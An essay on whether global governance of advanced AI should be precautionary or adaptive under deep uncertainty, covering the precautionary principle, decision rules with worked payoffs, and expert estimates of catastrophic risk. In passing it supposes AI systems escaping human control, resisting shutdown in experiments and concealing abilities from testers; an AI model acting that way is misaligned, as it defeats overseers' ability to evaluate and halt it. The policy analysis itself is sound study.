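# Precautionary and Adaptive Global Governance of Advanced AI under Deep Uncertainty

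## The governance problem and the terms of the debate

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their more capable successors. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a common framework for managing the technology's risks "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By then, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for slower development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. A group of American technology executives had also agreed, at a meeting with President Donald Trump, to follow a voluntary code of conduct.

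This dispute is partly about money and power, but people of goodwill would still disagree because nobody can establish how likely the worst outcomes are. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), the executives who asked for a slowdown cited AI systems that might improve themselves and a possible loss of human control. Such harm could be extreme and irreversible. Advocates of precautionary governance conclude that governments should restrict the technology first and relax the restrictions once they know more, while advocates of adaptive governance want rules that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives.

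### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for chances people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances they cannot. An insurer that covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk in this sense, because it knows roughly how many will burn, though not which ones, and can set its premiums accordingly. Knight argued that a measurable chance is hardly an uncertainty at all, since a business can plan around it. Someone who opens a new kind of restaurant has no comparable record of past cases, and Knight traced profit to situations of that sort.

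Knight's distinction concerns only the odds, while deep uncertainty is broader. The American research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, defines it as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of how the forces at work relate to each other, the probabilities, and the value of the possible outcomes. A school-leaver choosing a profession is in roughly this position. Nobody can tell her the odds that a trade will still pay in thirty years or reliably explain how work leads to a contented life, and she may want different things at fifty than at eighteen.

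To see what this does to a decision about AI, suppose that a government is considering a limit on the training of larger models. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a catastrophe without the limit, *p*₁ the probability with it, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the limit, including the benefits that people forgo. On an ordinary cost-benefit test the limit is worth having if

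(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

The insurer could fill in every term of this calculation, but for advanced AI people dispute all of them. There is no series of past cases from which to estimate *p*₀, and even the sign of *p*₀ − *p*₁ is open to argument. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that restrictions in liberal democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This disagreement is about the model, and it covers both the direction and the size of the effect. As for *L* and *C*, some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss that outweighs any finite benefit, but Winter and Bullock are not convinced that the possible benefits are any less "infinite" than the risks.

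Deep uncertainty is far from total ignorance, since developers can test their systems and governments can collect accident reports. People also disagree about whether to estimate probabilities when no reliable ones exist. Climate researchers have argued over this for years. Some hold that the science does not support probabilities for future warming scenarios, while others reply that if experts don't supply them, less informed people will. The same argument can be made for AI, and it has some force because a government behaves as if it had some view of the odds whether or not it acts. However, a probability based on an expert's guess is still not a measured frequency.

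### Why control tends to come too early or too late

Governments cannot simply wait for uncertainty about a technology to clear, because the technology becomes harder to change in the meantime. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, explained this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, firms, users and other technologies have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, hardly anyone could have foreseen how motor cars would pollute the air and reshape towns. By the time everyone could see these effects, people had built the towns around cars.

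AI presents both halves of the dilemma. On knowledge, Winter and Bullock observe that AI systems may have capabilities that even their makers don't know about at first. On control, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to secure a way out before they depend on a system. She said a country that buys access to a model must be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also thought action was already coming too late.

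Collingridge's own remedy was disciplined trial and error: taking small steps, keeping designs flexible and decisions dispersed, and ensuring that mistakes are found quickly and do little damage. Much of adaptive governance comes from this idea. It works when mistakes are survivable and someone notices them in time. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI doubt that these conditions will hold, because they think the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to learn from it.

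A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which is that technology often changes faster than laws, regulators and courts can. ("Pacing" by itself refers to a proposal to limit the rate at which AI capabilities advance without stopping development.) The American writer Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while institutions change incrementally. People are poor at anticipating exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade forecast that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing at about 25 per cent a year. At that rate an industry doubles in a little over three years, so a law that takes three years to draft and pass will apply to an industry about twice the size of the one its drafters studied.

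Passing a law quickly is not enough if the law then stays the same. The United States Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock use the episode to argue against regulating based on predictions. It could equally support the conclusion that Congress needed a rule that an agency could revise when the prediction failed.

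The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are distinct, although some writers treat them as one problem. A parliament could legislate overnight without knowing a young technology's effects, or know those effects perfectly and still act years too late. According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned of both problems in June 2026, when it said the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". Testing and compulsory reporting help with missing knowledge, while the remedy for slow law is to give regulators standing powers to amend the rules or to slow the technology down.

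### Three questions that separate the positions

Precautionary and adaptive governance are best thought of as two ends of a range. An example near the precautionary end is the licensing of medicines in the United States, where a company may not sell a drug until it has shown the regulator that the drug is safe and effective. Winter and Bullock mention proposals to treat AI this way, as well as proposals to prohibit AI research outright. The adaptive end consists of rules and institutions that their designers expect to revise, and that include monitoring and review dates from the start. Many positions fall in between, such as the European Union's version of precaution, which weighs the disadvantages of regulating against those of failing to regulate. The American writer Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation", which would leave AI to existing laws and voluntary standards, lies outside the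 range because it includes no new binding rules.

The positions differ on three separate questions, and an answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. They therefore do not fall on a single scale between two ends.

A precautionary approach calls for governments to act before the evidence of harm is conclusive. An adaptive approach can also start early, if building the capacity to regulate counts as acting. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now but spend almost without limit on expert staff, secure testing and legal powers that they could use if a danger became clear. They argue that this capacity takes years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Building it now also keeps later choices open, which has a value of its own.

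The burden of proof determines what happens while the risks are unknown, so under deep uncertainty it can decide the whole dispute. A developer cannot prove that a new system will never contribute to a catastrophe, and a regulator cannot prove that it will, so whichever of them must provide the proof loses. Winter and Bullock object on these grounds to the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which in their view would prohibit transformative AI (systems that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) for the foreseeable future. They prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run, though they admit that this rule of thumb is almost as rough as the one they reject. Their rule also places the burden of proof on someone, and the historical record supports it less than it seems to, because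 nobody would be here to consult that record if an earlier technology had ended civilisation.

The last question is how easily the rule can be changed later. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, which makes an early mistake more damaging. Supporters of precaution may still want a rule to be somewhat hard to change, so that a safeguard is not dropped the first time it becomes inconvenient. A single law can be precautionary on some of these questions and adaptive on others. For example, a parliament could forbid the training of systems above a certain size unless the developer shows that they are safe, and let the ban lapse after two years unless members vote to renew it. That law would be precautionary in its timing and burden of proof, and adaptive in how easily it can be changed.

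Whether a rule is binding and how easily it can be amended are separate design choices, though "binding" is often mistakenly equated with "rigid" and "voluntary" with "flexible". The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, binds its parties, yet they can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. Voluntary rules can also be slow to change. No federal law in the United States limits how long scientists may grow a human embryo in the laboratory, but researchers there kept to a 14-day limit that a government advisory board had proposed in 1979, and the international society for stem cell research relaxed its own version of the limit only in 2021.

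### Why the question is a global one

Although a country could in principle answer all of this for itself, one reason to look beyond national governance is that the harm can cross borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said before the November summit in Barbados that developers may build models in only a couple of places while "the risk can travel anywhere". Countries are also very unequally prepared. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A small state may therefore be harmed by a system that it did not build, cannot test and has no power to regulate at the source.

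The other reason is that one state's ambition may undo another's restraint. Two countries may both prefer longer safety testing, but if each would rather cut its testing short than fall behind, both will cut it short and end up worse off by their own standards. Guterres had this in mind in September 2026 when he warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

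Winter and Bullock count the likelihood that research would continue elsewhere as a reason against domestic restrictions, while supporters of an international agreement think it shows that domestic restrictions are not enough. Which conclusion is sounder depends largely on whether the leading states could reach an agreement and verify each other's compliance. If only a few countries can build the most capable systems, an agreement among them might cover most of the danger for a time. But it would also subject all other countries to rules they had no part in writing, and Mottley has already complained that small states seldom get a say in the rules that affect them.

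The leading states are not close to such a bargain. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Even a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in convening talks on the non-military uses of AI divided a General Assembly committee. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and both the United States and the European Union raised objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The framework that Guterres wants would itself be mild, and Gill describes it as neither a treaty nor regulation.

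Anyone who asks for more than that must answer two questions. The first is whether an extreme but possibly very unlikely harm justifies strong international oversight, with binding obligations on states and companies. Winter and Bullock accept the argument from catastrophic harm as sound in theory but deny that it has obvious consequences for AI policy, so the dispute is partly about what follows from a premise both sides can accept.

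The second question is whether binding rules could suppress the search for solutions, including solutions to the dangers of AI. Researchers learn some things about a technology only by building and using it, so a rule against building it would also prevent that learning. Critics of strict regulation often cite nuclear power. Winter and Bullock think regulatory barriers kept it from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. They also grant that nobody sensible would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and they expect transformative AI could have military uses of comparable importance.

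## Precautionary principles and other rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

The precautionary principle is the usual legal argument for restricting a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when officials were dealing with acid rain and a polluted North Sea, and later spread into treaties. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. Lawyers have since applied it outside environmental policy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, applies it to the existential threat from AI as part of its argument that international law obliges states to regulate the technology.

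The precautionary principle has no single text, and people who disagree about applying it to AI often have different versions in mind. Each version has to specify what kind of threat counts, how much evidence of the threat is enough, and what a government should then do.

### Four versions of the principle

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The standard strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American campaign group. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners agreed on it at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a proportionate version for EU institutions, partly to stop governments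 from using precaution as an excuse to protect their own industries. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed a version for catastrophic harm.

| Version | Threat that counts | Evidence of the threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Something short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
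| Strong (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may remain unproven | Take precautionary measures, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |
| Proportionate (2000) | Potentially dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, that leaves the risk uncertain | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection and open to review |
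| Catastrophic harm (2006) | Catastrophe | The worst case is possible, even if nobody knows how likely it is | Take special precautions against the worst case |

A minister who accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle could not reject a reporting rule for AI developers merely because nobody has proved that AI could escape human control, but could still reject it as too expensive. Sunstein calls such versions a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn, but he thinks the truism is worth repeating to private groups that demand unambiguous evidence of harm. The harder task, in his view, is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

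The strong version covers even threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it does not mention cost. It also does not specify what the proponent of an activity must prove. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth in the United States, gave the strictest answer when he told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". That standard is higher than the one for a criminal conviction, and no AI developer could meet it.

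The European Commission says that before officials invoke the precautionary principle, they must identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. They should also consider a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible, which matters for AI because the experts are so divided. The response can be as mild as a research programme or a public warning, and sometimes it should be no action at all. A total ban may be disproportionate for some risks but the only adequate response to others. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, officials can also use the principle to stop the distribution of a product or order its withdrawal. These measures work better for food than for AI models that anyone can download and copy.

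Under the European Commission's guidelines, a measure stays in force for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The Commission wants governments to revise measures as knowledge grows and warns them not to use tight budgets as an excuse for slow reviews. The guidelines already contain much of what advocates of adaptive governance want. But a restriction under them stays in force if no new evidence arrives, unlike a ban that lapses on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

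Sunstein's own version of the precautionary principle still allows regulators to act on thin evidence, but only to prevent disasters. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he had already suggested that regulators who cannot assign probabilities to catastrophes might do best to identify the worst case under each option and avoid the worst of these, provided they consider the cost.

Precaution can also mean very different regulatory tools. The American legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished versions that only permit regulation under uncertainty from versions that require a margin of safety, the best available technology or an outright prohibition. For AI, a margin of safety might mean releasing only systems well below the level at which testers find dangerous abilities. A best-technology rule would let developers continue if they used the strongest known safeguards, while a prohibition would stop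 them until they showed that the risk was negligible. An official who endorses "the precautionary principle" could mean any of these, so the endorsement alone does not settle whether binding international oversight is justified.

### The objection that strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it gives no guidance, because inaction, strict regulation and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment. CFCs, the ozone-depleting refrigerants controlled by the Montreal Protocol, illustrate the problem. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Many substitutes also warm the climate. A regulator required to block anything that might do harm would have had to block both CFCs and their substitutes, but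 this would also have done harm, because food and vaccines spoil without refrigeration.

The strong version of the precautionary principle has the same problem when applied to AI. It forbids training a more capable system, since the system might escape control. It also forbids banning that training, since the ban's proponents cannot prove that a ban is safe. A ban might delay medical treatments or, as Winter and Bullock fear, leave the research to authoritarian states.

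Sunstein thinks people find the strong version helpful only because they notice some risks and miss others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they fear hazards that come easily to mind. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and they overlook the wider effects of regulation. This is plausible, but it doesn't favour either side on AI, since a catastrophe that has never happened does not come easily to mind, and people who already depend on a technology may see its restriction as the loss.

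Defenders of precaution have mostly replied by narrowing the principle so that it no longer forbids everything. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner ties it to maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. He adapted the conditions for using this rule from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have unacceptable worst outcomes. Gardiner adds that decision-makers should consider only realistic threats.

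Maximin avoids the paralysis of rejecting every option, because it compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including restriction, and one of them is normally the least bad. However, the principle applies less often because its conditions must be met. Advanced AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities, but it may not meet the condition that people care little about further gains, since someone with an untreatable disease may care a great deal about what AI could add to medicine. The requirement that threats be realistic also reintroduces a rough judgement of probability, and people disagree about whether a loss of control over AI is realistic.

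Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) proposes a different way to repair the principle. Steel asks regulators to specify the kind of threat and the standard of evidence that justify a precaution, then apply the same version of the principle to the precaution itself. If that version also rules out the precaution, regulators cannot use it to justify the precaution. Steel calls this test consistency. He pairs it with efficiency, which means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass, and treats the two together as proportionality.

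Suppose a government wants to license large training runs and accepts a plausible route to global catastrophe as sufficient evidence. Critics can then describe a plausible route from licensing to catastrophe, such as a less careful country taking the lead, and the licensing scheme fails Steel's test. The government could demand stronger evidence, such as experiments in which AI systems resist shutdown, but its own case for licensing would then have to meet that standard too. A duty to report dangerous incidents would pass much more easily, because it is hard to see how reporting could cause a catastrophe. Steel's test therefore works well for mild measures and for threats where the evidence is lopsided, but it does much less to settle arguments about the strictest measures.

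Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), confine the principle to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet will eventually lose everything, even at good odds. If each new AI system carries a chance *r* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* systems is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If each system carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a thousand systems without one is about 37 per cent. Taleb and colleagues leave ordinary accidents to ordinary risk management, because society can absorb them and learn from them.

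Few activities threaten ruin, so this version seldom forbids every option. However, the formula applies only if the risk stays the same from one system to the next. If safety research halved the risk each time, starting from one in a thousand, the total risk would never exceed two in a thousand, however many systems followed. The argument also gives a clear answer only if restriction carries no comparable risk of its own, which anyone who thinks AI could prevent an engineered pandemic will deny. People also disagree about what counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues applied their argument to genetically modified crops, but critics denied that such crops could cause ruin.

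These replies support a precautionary principle for extreme threats, the kind people fear from advanced AI, but not the strong version as a general rule. Defenders of this narrower principle have to compare risks and show that restriction is safer than the alternatives, rather than rely on the burden of proof alone.

### Innovation principles and the proactionary principle

Opponents of precaution have written principles of their own. In Europe, a forum of industrial companies has promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, under which EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar concern in California, where critics argued that a bill called SB 1047 would discourage innovation. Its supporters meant the bill to reduce the danger from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to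 exist".

On a modest reading, the innovation principle only requires officials to consider all the drawbacks of a rule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), an American think tank, went further, presenting the principle as the alternative to precaution in AI policy and complaining that some policies were "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios". The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, has also criticised precaution, and prefers rules for specific applications of general-purpose AI to one overarching regime.

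The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle is the opposite of strong precaution. More considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, even critical, to humanity, and would place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. In his view, regulators should judge risks by the available science rather than popular fears, consider the opportunities lost to a restriction, and keep measures in proportion to the probability and size of the effects. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares the precautionary principle to a red light in law and the proactionary principle to a green light, with many hybrids in between.

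Permitting a technology by default has the same weakness as prohibiting it by default, since under deep uncertainty the choice of who bears the burden of proof decides the outcome in advance. More's proactionary principle does not quite support unlimited freedom, though. It allows restrictions in proportion to the harm, so an enormous harm could justify a severe restriction, and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would also end the innovation the principle is meant to protect.

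The economist Kim Kaivanto argues that precaution and innovation conflict only in their strong forms. People who hold a strong form treat one kind of loss as infinite or refuse to trade it against anything else, so opposing groups have nothing to bargain over. In the weak forms, all losses are finite, and a regulator can weigh them against each other. Kaivanto does this with signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling signals from noise.

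Suppose that tests give each AI system a score, and that harmful systems tend to score higher than harmless ones, but with a lot of overlap. The regulator needs a cut-off above which to intervene. For any score, one can ask how many times more probable it is from a harmful system than from a harmless one. The best cut-off is the score at which that ratio equals

(chance of harmless ÷ chance of harmful) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a miss).

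If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm and the chance of harm is one in ten, the threshold is 9 × 1/100, or 0.09. The regulator should then intervene unless the score is more than eleven times as probable from a harmless system as from a harmful one. With weak tests, almost any score will lead to a restriction, as weak precaution recommends. If the chance of harm is one in ten thousand, the threshold rises to about 100, and the regulator should approve the system unless the score is more than about a hundred times as probable from a harmful system as from a harmless one. The same formula therefore also yields a weak innovation principle. In less extreme cases, the regulator waits and monitors.

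If tests cannot distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones at all, people who set the threshold below one will want a restriction and people who set it above one will want none. Kaivanto expects people to polarise this way when they stop trusting the science. Better tests might therefore narrow the dispute over AI more than further argument about principles would.

The OECD's *The PP and innovation* also suggests that precaution and innovation might be reconciled to some extent. But Kaivanto's version requires a probability of harm and a set of finite costs, and under deep uncertainty people agree on neither. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will contest the numbers. The model suits regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product on a limited scale for a limited time while a regulator watches, but only for particular applications. Nobody can fully estimate the costs of a mistake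 about a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list all its uses.

### Four decision rules applied to one choice

Decision theorists have worked out more exact rules for such choices. To compare them, suppose that a government can restrict advanced AI now, let development continue under regulations that tighten in stages at agreed warning signs, or pass no special regulations. AI will turn out to be either benign or hazardous, and *p* is the chance that it is hazardous. The payoffs below are invented.

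| Option | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hazardous | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 40 | 30 | 60 | 40 − 10*p* |
| Staged rules | 80 | −10 | 40 | 80 − 90*p* |
| No special rules | 100 | −1,000 | 1,030 | 100 − 1,100*p* |

If AI is hazardous, staged rules do worse than immediate restriction, because some harm occurs before the government restricts it. With no special rules, no restriction follows, and the result is a disaster.

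A government that maximises expected value weights each payoff by its probability. If *B* is an option's payoff when AI is benign and *H* its payoff when AI is hazardous, then

expected value = (1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × *H*.

With these payoffs, the government does best to pass no special rules if *p* is below about 2 per cent, adopt staged rules if *p* is between 2 and 50 per cent, and restrict if *p* is higher. This method uses everything in the table, but it requires a value for *p*, and people cannot agree on one.

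Under maximin the government ignores *p* and chooses the option with the highest value of

min(*B*, *H*).

Maximin chooses restriction because its worst payoff is 30, compared with −10 for staged rules and −1,000 for no special rules. It would still choose restriction if the payoff from staged rules in the benign case were 80 million instead of 80, which is hard to defend. Gardiner's conditions guard against such results because they support maximin only where the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. A payoff of −1,000 is surely unacceptable, but society could perhaps bear −10. If so, Gardiner's principle rules out the option of no special rules without requiring an immediate restriction.

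Regret is the gap between what an option pays and what the best option would have paid in the same circumstances. A government that follows minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest value of

max(*B*\* − *B*, *H*\* − *H*),

where *B*\* and *H*\* are the best payoffs available in each case, here 100 and 30. Restriction falls short by 60 if AI is benign. Staged rules fall short by 20 if AI is benign and by 40 if it is hazardous, so their largest regret is 40, the smallest of the three options. The government therefore adopts staged rules, again without any probabilities.

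This argument supports adaptive governance, but the rule has a weakness in that an option the government would never choose can change the rule's ranking of the other two. If passing no special rules were impossible, the best payoff in the benign case would be 80, and restriction and staged rules would tie with a largest regret of 40 each.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on one number. Under maxmin expected utility, the government takes a range of values for *p*, from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and chooses the option with the highest value of

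min [(1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × *H*], for *p* between *p*₁ and *p*₂.

All three options have lower payoffs if AI is hazardous, so only the top of the probability range matters in this example. If the range runs from 1 to 10 per cent, the lowest expected payoffs are 39 for restriction, 71 for staged rules and −10 for no special rules, so the government adopts staged rules. If the range reaches 60 per cent, the figures are 34, 26 and −560, so it chooses restriction. With a single probability, the rule leads to the same choice as expected value, and with a range from 0 to 100 per cent it leads to the same choice as maximin. Its drawback is that one pessimistic expert can determine the choice by widening the range, so someone still has to judge whose estimates to include.

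### If the brake fails

Staged rules do well in this example because they limit the damage to −10 if AI is hazardous. Suppose instead that the brake fails because nobody notices the warning sign or regulators cannot act on it in time, and the payoff is −500. The largest regret under staged rules rises from 40 to 530, so a government that follows minimax regret now restricts. Staged rules have the highest expected value only if *p* is between about 3.8 and 7 per cent. Under maxmin expected utility with a range of 1 to 10 per cent for *p*, the government also switches to restriction, because the lowest expected payoff from staged rules drops from 71 to 22.

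A real brake would have some probability *q*, between 0 and 1, of working when the government needs it, so the average payoff from staged rules in the hazardous case is −500 + 490*q*. When *p* is 10 per cent, staged rules have a higher expected value than restriction if the brake works more than about 35 per cent of the time. That threshold rises to about 76 per cent when *p* is 20 per cent and about 89 per cent when *p* is 30 per cent. Under minimax regret, a government that treats brake failure as a separate possibility will restrict however reliable the brake is, because the rule does not use the probability of failure.

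The case for adaptive rules therefore depends heavily on whether governments can spot a warning sign and halt AI development in time. The probability that they can, *q*, is as unknown as the probability of disaster, *p*, but it is easier to investigate. Governments can rehearse an emergency halt, time it, and check whether anyone spotted the warning sign, but they cannot rerun the development of AI to see how often it ends in disaster. Drills would probably overstate *q*, because they cannot fully reproduce the behaviour of an AI system that conceals its abilities from testers.

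## How much a small chance of catastrophe should weigh

A government that compares expected values must assign a single value to *p*, the chance that advanced AI proves hazardous, and even one that uses maxmin expected utility must specify a range. Many people have offered estimates, which run from about 0.1 per cent to 70 per cent, so they disagree even about whether the chance is small.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

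In the most widely quoted survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The question set no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive but lose control of their affairs. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question.

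In the newest large panel, run between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts a narrower question about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median estimate of 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The answers varied with the speed of AI progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 1 per cent by 2050 if AI remains merely a capable assistant, and 5 per cent if it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. By 2100 those figures rise to 2 and 10 per cent.

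The same panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 70 per cent chance, and the general public gave 35 per cent.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Many risk-governance frameworks treat such a chance as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the risks in the study include fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" presumably covers harms far short of the death of a tenth of humanity.

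Some people who build these systems give much higher figures than the panels. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew public attention to such estimates. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports a figure of about 50 per cent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of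 irreversible loss of control very soon.

Many advocates of strong oversight therefore deny that the catastrophe they worry about is a remote possibility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a 20 per cent estimate of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a range of 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei was speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which is broader than extinction, although others often quote his figure as an extinction estimate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

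This disagreement is not new, and discussion has done little to reduce it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to bring together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

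### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, but forecasters have a poor record on the pace of AI progress. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted when an AI system would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

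This matters for the risk estimates because the experts think faster progress is more dangerous. Their overall estimate for 2050 is 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, the experts would be giving rapid progress about a one-in-four chance. Raising that to three in four would double the overall estimate to 4 per cent. This calculation is rough, since medians need not combine this way and progress could fall between slow and rapid. It suggests that correcting the known mistake would raise the estimate considerably but leave it well below Bengio's. The corrected estimate would still depend on the experts being right about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

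There is hardly any evidence against which to check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific although no data support it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that analysts can't even list the events whose probabilities they want. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a drug causes it, whereas nobody has yet thought of some of the disasters AI could cause. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate their likelihood and cost, much as American insurers already do for imaginary terrorist attacks. Writing the scenarios could also calm some fears, because a vague story often looks less plausible once someone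 has to fill in the steps.

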